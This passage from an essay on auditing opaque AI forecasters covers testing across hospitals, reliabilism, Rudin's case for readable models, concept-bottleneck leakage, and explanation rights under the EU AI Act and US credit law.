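An auditor could test the model under many different conditions instead of identifying its features. Suppose the auditor picks k hospitals at random from all those that will use a model, and the model works well at every one. With 95% confidence, the share of hospitals where it fails is then at most

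1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a model performs well at every hospital in a random sample, the share of all hospitals where it fails could still be as high as 53% for a sample of four, 26% for ten and 5% for 59, at 95% confidence. The test of Epic's second sepsis model covered many visits but only four health systems. The many visits made the results for each system more precise, but they could not make up for the small number of systems. Even if the four had been a random sample with good results throughout, the model could still have failed at about half of the others.

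One advantage of varied testing over studying the model is that an auditor can find out how two hospitals differ, such as in their scanners or patients' ages, without knowing anything about the network. But the tests can't reveal a shortcut that works everywhere the auditor looks, such as identifying a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. They also can't include conditions that don't exist yet.

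Partial knowledge of the features may be enough if the auditor knows what is about to change. A hospital that plans to stop using corner markers only needs to know whether the forecasts depend on them. It could digitally remove the markers from 300 randomly chosen images and run the model again. If no forecast changes noticeably, the hospital can be 95% confident that removing the markers would noticeably change fewer than 1% of forecasts. A new scanner, however, may alter the whole image, and Zech and colleagues found that most individual regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source.

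### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to people who don't know all of its relevant steps, and essentially opaque if they cannot know them all. Many simulations have far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If scientists had to check every step to be justified in believing a result, they could not justifiably believe most of their simulations.

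Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answer this question with a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine is more likely to get another tomorrow than someone who gets a lucky cup from an unreliable one. This is true even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

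In its traditional form, the theory requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require believers to show that it is. This contradicts the first premise, but it doesn't help an auditor, whose job is to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore add that scientists must be able to justify the methods they use to judge reliability. They concede that they can't say where this chain of justifications ends.

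Several kinds of evidence can indicate that a simulation is reliable, but some are harder to get for a forecaster that learned its own features.

| Evidence | For a simulation | For a forecaster that learned its features |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves the chosen equations correctly | Auditors can check the code, but nobody wrote down which features it should compute |
| Validation | Results match measurements | Forecasts match outcomes |
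| Robustness | Differently built models give the same result | Models trained on the same data can share errors |
| Past use | The techniques worked in earlier simulations | The training method worked on earlier problems, which may have been different |
| Expert knowledge | Experts approve the assumptions and know what range of results to expect | Experts can notice odd forecasts but can't review what the model assumes |

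Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, while the other divided the population into regions and modelled travel between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the regional one it affected 5–10% more of the population. The agreement on timing is informative because the two simulations were very different. Agreement among AI weather models is weaker evidence because they share errors.

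A physics-based weather model also has too many steps for anyone to follow, but its developers know which physical laws they built into it and can use them to judge whether it should still work in conditions that have never occurred. GraphCast's developers can't list what their network learned. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process which is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. Their theory explains how people can justifiably believe the results of a process they can't follow, but not how to recognise a similar situation when nobody knows which features the model uses.

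### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine provides the best examples for the reliabilist side. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted the theory. Researchers hoped beta-carotene would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because participants who took it with a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually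 have a theory of why they should work.

Defenders of opaque models argue that where people understand causes poorly, careful tests are better evidence than explanations. They add that doctors often can't explain their own judgements either, and that preferring a readable model can lead to more deaths. If an opaque model detects 90 of 100 sepsis cases and a readable one detects 85, choosing the readable model means missing five more patients.

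The comparison with drugs supports using an opaque model only if it has passed a trial like those used for drugs, and only for the purpose and the kind of patients in that trial. Many defenders of opaque medical models ask for much the same. Regulators usually approve a drug for particular conditions after randomised trials, whereas many forecasting models have only a record of past accuracy. A trial would also show what happens when people act on the forecasts, which a record may not. In addition, an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but the feature that a network relies on may be present in one hospital and absent in the next.

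Critics reply that a less accurate model can still do more good if doctors act on more of its correct alerts. If doctors act on 60% of the opaque model's 90 correct alerts and 80% of the readable one's 85, they treat 54 patients with the first and 68 with the second. But readability didn't have this effect in the experiments with New York apartments, so a hospital can't assume it and would have to measure how its own staff respond.

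Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original data or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly treats interpretability as a means to other ends, which people can often reach in other ways. For example, tests at more hospitals can show whether a model works elsewhere, and comparing its errors across groups can reveal some kinds of discrimination. This seems right when such tests are feasible, but when they aren't, as with a record-breaking storm, knowledge of the model's features may be the only evidence available.

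### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people seldom have to choose between accuracy and readability. She recommends building readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

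Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

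For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. CORELS found this list by minimising

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible ones, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them and took less than a minute on the Florida data.

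Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because people designed it without machine learning, and Rudin points out that it would probably be readable if the company published it. Her other evidence is more relevant. She reports that standard machine-learning methods predict new arrests about as well as readable models do. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped the team more, because they revealed errors in the data that the team could correct. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest for opaque models with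 explanations, but a readable model performed just as well and won a prize.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. The existence of so many good models is also why a record can't reveal which features a model uses. Even if there is a readable model, its forecasts for individual people may differ from the opaque model's, so it can't serve as an explanation of the opaque model.

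All of these examples use tables in which each column already means something, such as a person's age or a cable's inspection history. Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing, so a person or a model must first turn the pixels into features. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images. Her solution is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The weighted similarities determine the answer, so they accurately explain the final step, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. But another learned network calculates the similarities, so a person can see which two heads were matched without knowing how the network matched them.

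Comparisons from 2026 show that the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies, though few isolate the effect of readability. Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than the simpler formula it replaced, but Epic also began adjusting the model to each hospital, so the extra complexity may not explain the improvement. Bankruptcy forecasts improved a lot with a dictionary written by people. The physics-based weather model did best on record-breaking days, so a user who cares mainly about records would have lost accuracy by choosing an opaque model.

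Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models in some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule would take little work to follow and would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement. These accuracy figures should include results on data from other places or later years.

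### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a network that people can partly read. Its first part converts the raw input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as fluid around the lungs. Its second part, often a simple formula, makes the forecast from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the forecast changes.

The scores can carry information that their names don't mention, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose the formula for a patient's risk is

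risk = 0.1 + 0.5 × (fluid score)

and any score above 0.5 counts as fluid. The network gives patients with fluid a score of 0.9 at one hospital and 0.6 at another. It has identified the fluid correctly in every patient, but it forecasts a risk of 55% at the first hospital and 40% at the second. If the first hospital has more deaths, training can produce this difference because it improves the forecasts. A reader would attribute the higher risk to more fluid when it comes from recognising the hospital.

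An auditor can test for this by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it enters the formula. Both patients then have a forecast of 60%. If rounding makes the model much less accurate, the exact scores carried useful information. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as how much fluid there is, so the auditor would still have to identify it. With ten concepts, rounding also limits the formula to 1,024 different forecasts. The formula can't use anything missing from the list of concepts, so accuracy tends to suffer when people can't name everything in an image that helps to predict the outcome.

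The language model that forecast Frontier's bankruptcy similarly used named factors and a calculation. If a system like this is given a market price before it chooses the weights, it can choose weights that bring the result close to that price. Every factor could be accurate and the arithmetic correct, even though the price determined the forecast. An auditor could have one copy of the system set the weights without the price and check whether the forecast stays the same.

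### What the affected person is owed

A forecaster can be reliable enough to use and still leave someone with a fair complaint. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants, but it rejects a woman because of a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name. Nobody can tell from the model's accuracy rate that it made a mistake about her. If the lender tells her it rejected her because of the bankruptcy, she can prove that the bankruptcy isn't hers.

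The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. People who know the rules can prepare for a decision, and afterwards they can correct a mistake or object to the rule itself. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record would find nothing to correct in the three-rule list, because his age and sex are recorded correctly. He could still object that a court shouldn't treat him as a risk for being a young man, and better accuracy would not answer that objection.

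This argument doesn't require a full explanation of the model. The woman needs to know about the bankruptcy, but not how the network combined it with 100 other inputs. The argument also applies only to decisions about a person. A hurricane forecast isn't one, and officials who order an evacuation can justify it by the forecaster's record and the danger of staying.

Lenders may object that applicants who know the rules will game them. Rudin replies that if gaming works, the model was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. That is a reasonable aim for credit scores, but the argument is less convincing for fraud detection, where criminals can stop doing whatever gave them away and continue the fraud.

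### Rights to an explanation in Europe and the United States

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

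The original timetable had *Article 86* apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the general starting date did not change. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the new timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions to that date, so by its wording the right already applies.

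It is unclear whether the right already applies in practice, because the postponed parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. For the listed uses, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its model is not legally a high-risk system and that the right doesn't cover it. The article also doesn't specify how closely an explanation has to match the model's calculation. Rudin raised the same concern about the EU's earlier data protection law, which she thought an inaccurate explanation might satisfy.

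In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it entitle rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees much consumer lending, published two documents on how this applies to AI. In the first, from 2022, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't remove their duty to give reasons, according to a summary in the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), said lenders could not pick reasons from a sample form if those weren't the actual reasons.

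The Bureau withdrew the 2022 document on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with the other document (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders had the same duty but less official advice on how to meet it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

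A lender with an opaque model has to find the main reasons for a decision before it can state them in a letter to the applicant, and attribution tools may give conflicting answers. It can check a proposed reason by querying the model. If the proposed reason is high debt, the lender can lower the debt in the application to a typical level and run the model again. It should check how far the score moves as well as whether the decision changes, because an applicant with high debt and a recent bankruptcy might be rejected for either one alone. If the score hardly moves, the lender should test debt together with related inputs, such as monthly repayments, before deciding whether to cite debt.
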